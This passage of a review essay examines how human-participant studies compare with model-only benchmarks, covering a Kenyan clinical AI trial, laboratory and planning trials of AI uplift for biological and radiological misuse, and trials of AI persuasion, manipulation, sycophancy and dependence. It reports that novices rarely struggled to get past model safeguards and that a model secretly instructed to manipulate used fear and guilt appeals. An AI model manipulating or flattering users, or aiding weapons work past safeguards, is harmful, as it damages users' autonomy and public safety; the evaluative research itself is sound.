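The studies so far measured only the user's answer or finished work, but a trial in Kenya also followed patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), studied 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. The patients saw clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to a records system with the AI Consult tool and 51 to the same system without it. The tool, which ran on GPT-4o, read what the officer typed and offered advice on diagnosis and treatment without being asked. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

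Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations rated those with AI higher. With AI, the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI arm and 2.0% in the control arm, a difference that was not significant.

After the researchers accounted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), although the two raw percentages make the tool look slightly harmful. The direction probably changed because the two arms were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI arm and only 24 to the control arm. The estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely,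 but the trial does not rule out a modest one.

Agweyu and colleagues give several reasons why better-rated decisions might not have produced healthier patients. A patient's recovery depends on much besides the consultation. Treatment failed less often than the researchers had expected, so the trial had too little statistical power, and Penda's standards were already fairly high. The officers were also free to ignore the tool. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert and judged its advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92%. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% and partly in another 57%, and the experts considered their choice justified in only 28% of all the cases.

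The ratings may also have improved more than the care did. The experts judged the written record, and an AI that prompts an officer to write fuller notes will improve that record whatever happens to the patient. The trial found no difference in how often officers used antibiotics correctly. Devex, a global development news outlet, describes an earlier study by OpenAI and Penda Health of nearly 40,000 visits, in which AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. From those figures alone, most readers would probably have expected a clearer benefit to patients than the later trial found.

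The Kenyan trial had no AI-alone condition, so it cannot show how well a benchmark would have predicted its result. It does show that a human study, like a model-only test, can measure a proxy instead of the outcome that matters. What clinicians write is a closer proxy for that outcome than what the model writes.

### Poor tests or a limit on testing

These studies show that particular model-only tests failed to predict results with users, not that all such tests must fail. Some of the tests had obvious faults. MedQA's multiple-choice questions contain all the relevant facts, whereas a patient has to work out which facts are relevant. When Bean and colleagues gave a model the whole scenario, it no longer had to get the story out of the patient. SWE-Bench Pro checks whether code passes tests, but a project's maintainers want much more than that.

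Test designers can fix such faults without recruiting participants. They could give a medical model incomplete, badly worded complaints and score it on whether it asks the right follow-up questions. The simulated patients were a step in this direction. They lowered the score for naming conditions from 95% to 61%, more than halfway to the human result, but brought the score for choosing an action no closer to it.

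The conversations give a rough idea of how much a better test of this kind could capture. The models mentioned a relevant condition to real users about 26 percentage points less often than they identified one on their own, and a good test with realistic messages might predict much of that drop. At least another 34 points were lost when users failed to pick out a relevant condition the model had mentioned, or did not believe it. Only a study of users could reveal this second drop, or that Merali's professionals made excellent drafts worse.

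A developer could estimate results with users by lowering a model's test score by the loss that earlier human studies found, but only if that loss stayed the same from one model to the next. Merali's data suggest that the loss in quality doesn't stay the same, because it grew as the models improved.

Bean and colleagues conclude that developers should test systems with diverse, real users before any public deployment in healthcare. Their results are good evidence for testing a new kind of medical chatbot this way, but are less useful for deciding whether every later version needs a new trial, because the study compared three models from the same period and did not follow one system as it improved.

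### Which way the error runs

Users often did worse than the model did alone, and what this means for safety depends on whether the task is harmful or beneficial. If the task is harmful, such as planning an attack, and the model scores 95% while people using it score 35%, the model's score overstates the danger, at least from people like the participants. The developer may then delay a release or add restrictions that were not needed. In the medical study, the task was beneficial and the harm came from failing at it, so the same gap meant that the model's score understated the danger. A developer who relied on the 95% would have offered the public a service that helped them no more than a search engine did.

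A model's own score can also understate the danger. In Merali's study, the weaker models working alone earned grades of about 3.3 to 3.7, roughly the same as people without AI, but people who used those models earned about 4.3. If the task had been dangerous, a developer who looked only at the models' own grades would have missed that increase.

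## What human studies have shown about biological misuse

Safety researchers have used human studies most for biological misuse, partly because AI companies word their commitments in this area in terms of what people could do with a model's help. Anthropic, for example, has pledged to identify whether its models "significantly help" individuals to deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), written by Amazon staff and outside specialists, compared several companies' policies and found that they largely depend on the same question of whether a model gives non-experts enough help to produce and use such a weapon reliably, which a benchmark score alone cannot answer.

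At first, companies could avoid the question of whether their models helped novices, because a model that knew less biology than biologists probably would not turn a novice into one. That reasoning no longer held in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. An organiser of the largest laboratory trial so far, writing for METR (2026), concluded that benchmarks alone were no longer enough to assess the risk. A score above the experts' removes one reason for thinking that a novice can't do the work with the model's help, but it doesn't show that a novice can.

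### Plans on paper

In the early studies, volunteers planned a biological attack and specialists graded the plans. In a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, 15 small teams planned attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta and colleagues report that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.64). The models dated from summer 2023 and sometimes refused to help.

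OpenAI's study, also from early 2024, had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant. But if experts do benefit more, a company that tests only novices may overlook the people AI helps most.

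Anthropic reported larger effects in 2025. In its trials, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The Claude 4 system card gave uplift ratios of about 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4. The Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model under stricter safeguards. But some trials of this kind have had only eight to ten participants, so one unusually good plan could noticeably change the ratio.

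In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of AI on writing a new plan and on improving an existing one. Some participants planned with the model from the start, while others planned without it on the first day. Some of this second group came back on another day to revise their plans with the model's help. Participants had some scientific education but had not completed a degree in the relevant field. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

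Some of the plans written with the model's help earned ratings equivalent to an expert's instructions. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift, one both statistically significant and large enough to matter, only for radiological weapons and not for biological ones. This result does not necessarily conflict with Anthropic's, since the companies tested different models on different tasks and graded the plans differently. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that companies' methods are too incompatible for anyone to combine the results, and these studies illustrate the problem.

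Anthropic has since run planning trials with a 2026 model and more expert participants. In a trial for its Claude Mythos Preview system card, biologists with doctorates or similar training averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reviewers considered none of the plans fully viable.

That last detail makes the ratios hard to interpret. One plan may score twice as many points as another because it omits fewer steps, but neither would work if both contain a fatal mistake. An uplift ratio of 2.5 in graded points therefore does not mean 2.5 times as many successful attacks. There could be no additional successful attacks, or a great many if AI moves planners from just below the level needed for a working plan to just above it.

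### Difficult questions on a computer

Studies can avoid relying on graders by using questions with known answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices tasks from eight benchmarks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In the AI condition, participants could use several models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers. In the other condition, participants could use the web but had to avoid AI features such as Google's AI summaries.

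Ten of the 57 novices, from fields such as philosophy and English, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each typically did one long coding or design task, either with or without AI.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, meaning the odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) with AI divided by the odds without it. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the uplift ratio as Vaccaro and colleagues define it is closer to 3.5. That is still a large effect, and the confidence interval is well above 1, the value that would indicate no effect.

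On the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark on which o3 had beaten the virologists, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. Experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22%. Novices with AI scored higher than the experts on a test about human pathogens (41% to 31%) but lower on a test of molecular biology (25% to 33%). These comparisons with experts should be treated with some caution because the novice scores come from only ten people, and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time.

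AI did not help on one long virology exercise, where people scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the most important scientific paper for the task. They suspect this removed much of the help AI could have given, because participants no longer had to find the right source. That is plausible, but they also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to answer, so the exercise is a poor test of this explanation.

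As in the studies of office workers and patients, people using the models often did worse than the models alone. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49%, almost double the score of the novices who used them. An apparent exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But the questions and answers were available online, and a few participants came across them, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that benchmark early.

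Zhang and colleagues' novices gained a great deal from using the models, as the models' own scores had at least suggested they would. In the British study of medical advice, by contrast, chatbots that almost always recognised a condition gave their users no advantage over people with a search engine. Zhang and colleagues' novices had more time than the British participants and could use several models. They also worked from a complete written question, so they did not have to work out which facts to mention.

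Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants in the AI condition gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. That conclusion is too strong, because they inferred the lack of difficulty from what participants wrote about their work, and many of the tasks were exam questions that a student might ask, which models are more likely to answer than an open request for help with a weapon.

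### Novices in a laboratory

Unlike the studies above, the pilot study described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* tested hands-on work. Ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine procedure there over three days. On the first attempt, three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model finished it, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, four in the o1 group and three in the internet-only group had finished. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so the results are a poor guide to what novices can do unaided.

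Active Site, a nonprofit that studies what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people in the Boston area worked in a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Most were undergraduates. Half had a background in biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques.

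All participants received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to an arm. The 76 people in the internet arm could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but the researchers blocked AI tools. The 77 in the AI arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They were not allowed to ask other people for help.

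The five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose materials that could not be combined into anything dangerous, and the virus that participants tried to produce does not cause disease. Three of the tasks formed the "core sequence": growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. Before the trial began, the researchers named completion of all three as their main outcome. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm of the trial each one came from.

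Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

In the last row, four people succeeded with AI and five without it. The risk ratio, which equals the uplift ratio U when the result is a success rate, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI either cutting novices' chances by about three quarters or more than doubling them. Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better.

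Because there were so few successes to compare, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value according to the model, was 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. This analysis was post hoc, meaning that the researchers decided on it after seeing the results. Such analyses deserve less trust than planned ones, because researchers can keep trying different analyses until one shows an effect.

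The AI arm also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI arm for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has also completed the first five, so a small early advantage is counted several times. A separate analysis counted only the furthest step each person reached. It put the probability that AI helped people progress at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

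AI helped most clearly with growing cells, where the AI arm succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and the people who kept attending may differ between the arms.

Hong and colleagues tested many of the same models as Zhang and colleagues. The models more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks, but their effect in the laboratory was small and uncertain. The comparison is rough because the participants also differed, but differences between the models are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

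### What people had expected

Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome before it was known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecasts were 12% for the internet arm and 27% for the AI arm.

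The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, against 8% and 16% for the superforecasters. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups might be partly chance. But their forecast for people without AI was more than four times too high, which suggests that they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. This error matters for any safety assessment that relies on expert judgement, because an expert who wrongly believes that novices can already do a dangerous task will underestimate how much a helpful model would add.

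Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people succeeded without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a modest benefit. The trial provides much better evidence against a very large benefit, because its confidence interval excludes a fivefold improvement, at least for these novices, models and tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern.

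Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters whether the result changed their estimates of the danger. Before the trial ended, the median forecaster put the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, at 0.3%. "Major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

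When the forecasters were asked to imagine the opposite result, a later trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they raised their median estimate to 0.7%. These are guesses about a very rare event, so the figures deserve little trust. But they show that the forecasters treated the trial as relevant evidence and thought a fivefold uplift would mean a higher risk, though less than five times higher.

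### Where the novices went wrong

A null result can have several causes, with different implications for future models. A model that knows more biology might not help novices much if they failed because they lacked practical skill, but if they failed because the models gave bad advice, better models could change the result quickly.

Hong and colleagues found signs of both. People in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to handle equipment, which a chatbot can only describe. Forty per cent of the AI arm never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. But participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have solved the problem. In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice on the cloning task, which required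 analysing DNA sequences.

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND published a closer look at that task, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They used the AI arm's notebooks and conversations to work out where people had failed. Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose the right materials from a list. They could do this entirely on a computer, so a language model should have been especially useful here.

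Rodriguez and colleagues found that many people in the AI arm who had requested the right materials had also requested wrong ones, and had then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in that arm who requested materials as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that the other 44 had known what to use and had failed in the laboratory. In their final attempts, however, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials, and another four had the right materials but the wrong method.

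That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the practical work, and 12 of them did. The correction raises the success rate among people who reached the laboratory with the right materials from 21% to as much as 41%. In the AI arm, more people failed by making a wrong choice at a step they could have done on a computer than chose correctly and then failed in the practical work.

The reanalysis changes the explanation for the null result, but participants with AI still completed the task no more often than participants without it. Rodriguez and colleagues examined only the AI arm, so nobody can tell from their work whether the internet arm chose the wrong materials more or less often. Hong and colleagues had reported that both arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. If they applied the same generous count to both arms, that comparison needs checking too.

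By a rough calculation, the mistakes could have halved the AI arm's success rate on the cloning task. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the arm's 77 people would have finished the task, or 32% instead of 16%. If the other tasks had stayed equally hard, the share completing the core sequence might also have doubled, to a little over 10%. That would be more than the internet arm's 6.6%, but far below the 27% that forecasters expected.

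Even this estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful or better at laboratory work. Those who chose the wrong materials would not necessarily have succeeded 41% of the time with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether they would have failed at the practical stage for another reason.

They also report that 2026 models no longer make several consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and handle badly written prompts much better. Both improvements matter for novices, who often don't know what to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it is based on the quality of the advice. Many patients in the medical study ignored correct advice, and novices in a laboratory might do the same.

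### The dispute over hands-on skill

The reanalysis adds to a wider disagreement about "tacit knowledge", the know-how people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A biologist may recognise unhealthy cells at a glance without being able to explain how. Some commentators thought the Active Site result confirmed that AI cannot easily pass on such knowledge, and that amateurs will therefore keep failing however good the models become. Others thought amateurs failed because the models of mid-2025 were not good enough.

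In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and four colleagues argue that a lack of tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier to biological misuse than many people assume. Drawing on some 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They think biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience.

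The trial gives them some support. Observers might have expected growing cells to depend more on tacit knowledge than any other task, because people usually learn it from a mentor. More than half of the internet arm did it without a mentor or AI. But the trial also provides evidence against them. Of the 29 people who chose the right materials and method for cloning, 17 still failed, and fewer than one in five participants in either arm produced the virus. The reanalysis does not cover virus production, so it is unclear whether bad advice explains the failures on that task.

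Claims about what beginners can learn by themselves are better tested on beginners than judged by experts. The SecureBio scientists' laboratory experience gives their view some weight, since most commentators on tacit knowledge don't know what the work involves. But the virologists in the forecasting study had that experience too, and they greatly overestimated novices.

Which part of the work is hard affects how much safety testing can measure without human participants. Testers can check a model's advice on choosing materials by asking the model, but this does not show whether a person will notice contamination or follow a correct instruction properly. A better benchmark can reveal less about the remaining difficulty when more of it lies in how people carry out the work.

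### Beyond the benchmark scores

Before these trials, the main evidence on novices was that models knew more than experts, which made a large effect in the laboratory seem likely. The Active Site trial lowered the expected effect for mid-2025 models. It also measured how often novices succeed without AI, which no model-only test could have done. The trial organiser who wrote for METR says that experts had disagreed widely about this rate, and that measuring it will make any future increase easier to interpret.

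The trial also showed testers what to examine. In November 2026, for instance, OpenAI introduced a benchmark that tests how well AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that earlier benchmarks relied on images and charts chosen for scientific papers, which may be much clearer than what people see at the bench. Such a benchmark can track whether models have improved at reading failed experiments, but not whether novices fail less often as a result.

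Much of the danger also lies outside what the laboratory trials covered. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and all the supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain. Participants also never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The success rates may therefore overstate what a novice could achieve alone. But a real attacker could spend longer than eight weeks, and could build or borrow better tools for using the models. METR's author says that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

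Trained biologists could also misuse AI, and it might help them more than novices because they can ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer. The planning studies with experts provide some weak evidence for this, but nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of experts using AI in a laboratory. Such a trial would be harder to run than one with novices, since experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

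There also appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected that about 7% of people with AI would complete the core sequence if the Active Site trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues found how many participants had failed at choosing materials, and that newer models avoid several of the mistakes behind those failures. By the rough calculation above, correcting that one choice might have been enough to bring the 2025 participants to the 11% forecast for 2030.

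## Harms that consist in a change in the user: persuasion, manipulation and dependence

With persuasion, manipulation and dependence, the harm is a change in the user, such as a false belief, a bad investment or growing loneliness. In the biology trials, researchers instead measured whether a model helped people do something dangerous. The case for human studies is strongest when the harm is a change in the user, because a message that looks manipulative may not affect anyone who reads it.

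### Chatbots against expert persuaders

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The researchers expect these methods to matter more than larger models or messages tailored to the reader. If they are right, a developer can't infer a model's persuasiveness from its general ability. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

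That study did not show whether AI could beat people who are good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who tried to change their mind, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

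Relative to that control group, the AI moved opinions by about 13 points, more than any group of people did:

| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved opinions | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

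All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Their results improved by one point, which was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by about four points.

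The AI lost its persuasive advantage when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. Normally it replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The claims did not have to be true, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

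A developer might therefore estimate a model's persuasiveness by counting its claims, which requires no participants, and periodically check the estimate against human studies. But a count that predicts changes in opinion may not predict people's actions well. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

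The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but the sums were very small and participants had only just received the money. The donation was also a safe substitute for a harm, like the harmless virus in the laboratory trial, and people might resist a swindler more than a fundraiser.

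### Manipulative techniques and their success

Persuasion can leave people better informed, so a persuasive model is not necessarily a manipulative one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason. The Google DeepMind researchers regard an attempt at manipulation as harmful even if it fails, because it disrespects the person's autonomy. On this view, evaluators can measure the harm of the attempt itself by examining the model's output. The rest of the harm depends on whether the attempt changes what the person believes or does.

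Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side. For some participants, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For others, they told it to pursue the same goal without deceiving anyone. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

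The researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the conversations about policy. When the model was told to manipulate, it used at least one in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Both versions changed participants' beliefs more often than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two. A tester who looked only at the replies would have missed this and considered the version told to manipulate more than three times as manipulative.

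Results on the other topics were mixed. In finance, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening beliefs that participants already leaned towards, but not at reversing beliefs. In health, it reversed beliefs more often than the other version or the cards did. The instruction to manipulate therefore made a difference in some settings, and the policy result alone doesn't show that manipulative techniques are useless. A model that uses a sentence to appeal to guilt also has less room for evidence, so a technique could work and still leave the overall result unchanged.

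Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These correlations are weak evidence that the techniques caused the difference, because a model may appeal to guilt when the user is already resisting. The study also did not correct for the number of correlations tested.

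Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency and success of manipulation need separate tests, and that a result from one country may not apply in another. Their evidence for the first conclusion is good, but their evidence for the second is harder to interpret. Indian participants usually differed from British and American ones in how often they changed their minds or took an action, but the researchers did not subtract each country's rates among people who read the cards. Some of the difference may therefore come from how people in each country respond to surveys and offers in general.

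### A month with a chatbot

People usually become dependent on something through repeated use, which a 14-minute conversation cannot reproduce. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

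On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues warn that the season or holidays could explain both changes, because the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to stay beyond five minutes, so someone having a bad month might both feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot more.

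The comparison between voice and text looks more secure, since the researchers assigned those at random. For the same amount of use, people with either voice version were less lonely than people who typed, by about 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale, and less dependent, by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a five-point scale. These differences are tiny, and they depend on holding time constant. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day and people with text typed for 4.4, so the adjustment compares an average voice user with an unusually keen text user. Random assignment no longer guarantees that these two people are alike.

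Longer daily use would also provide a stronger test. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and scored only 1.45 out of 5 for dependence when the researchers first measured it, a week into the trial. Many users of companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, spend far more time with them.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. The best trial of its effects from 2026 is by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Over three weeks, participants with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems. The researchers chose situations where flattery could do damage, such as thinking of ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

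In the main comparison, people given the flattering version still preferred to take advice from friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than people given the neutral version. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both effects have a standardised size (*d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores) of about 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small.

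Flattery had no significant effect on three of the trial's four main outcomes: how well participants felt other people understood them, how open they were to being wrong, and how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. It also did not reduce the time they said they spent with others, and their mood was no different from that of people with the other versions. The title's claim that human interaction feels "more effortful" comes from a separate experiment in which 592 people had a single conversation and then predicted how a talk with someone close to them would go.

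These modest results are useful because many people expect flattery to be either harmless or disastrous. In another of the experiments, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three versions wanted to continue with the flattering one, so letting users choose a style will probably not remove the problem.

The research review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks after the study the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. But if the participants were split into two equal groups, a simple comparison would have only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect as small as those in the flattery trial.

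### Slow harms and rare users

Short studies can exaggerate lasting effects as well as miss them. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating. It remains unknown whether the effects of many conversations add up.

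With loneliness and dependence, the greater worry is that harm grows slowly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, for about a year and reports that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing. It surveyed 1,182 people at the start but only 439 at the end, and those who dropped out may have lost interest in the chatbot or been doing badly. The participants also chose to use Character.AI, so unhappiness may have led to companionship as well as resulted from it.

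Researchers can vary the design of a chatbot companion and test whether strengthening a feature suspected of affecting users increases the effect, even though they could not expect people to comply with random assignment to a companion for five years. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial of this kind, in which participants had 20 daily sessions with models that sought or avoided a relationship to differing degrees. Because the researchers set this dose, the users' own eagerness cannot explain a difference between doses, as it can when people decide how long to chat.

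Most of this evidence relies on what people say about themselves, which may differ from what they do. In the Google DeepMind experiments on policy, the AI changed beliefs and made people more willing to sign petitions, but had no detectable effect on whether they gave up money. In health, it changed beliefs without detectably changing either action the researchers measured. In finance, it changed both beliefs and what people did with a small bonus. A study that asked only about beliefs would have been misleading about policy and health. A questionnaire can measure loneliness fairly directly, because loneliness is a feeling. But dependence involves behaviour too, and participants may not notice or admit how often they turn to a chatbot.

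As in uplift studies, the few users who matter most can be missed in an average. If one user in 1,000 is prone to delusions that a flattering chatbot would feed, a trial arm of 350 people has about a 70% chance of including no such user. Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery had no greater effect on people with weaker social networks, which is mildly reassuring about loneliness, but their trial was far too small to test rare vulnerabilities. Doctors' reports and records of real conversations are likely to be more useful than a trial for studying these vulnerabilities, although they give weaker evidence of cause.

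### Exposing people to the suspected harm

A moral objection to all these experiments is that researchers who suspect a chatbot makes people lonely or gullible should not give it to people to find out. The objection is more serious here than in the biology trials, where participants handled harmless materials and any danger would come from what an attacker might do later.

Defenders of these studies usually reply that companies already expose millions of people to the same systems without measuring the effects. A study in which people use ChatGPT for five minutes a day for a month adds little to the risks that many participants already run, and its findings may protect far more people than take part. This argument is convincing for ordinary products, but it doesn't apply to a model instructed to manipulate, which participants might never otherwise encounter. Researchers who test such models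 have to limit the harm through the design of the task, for example by using small sums of money and invented products.

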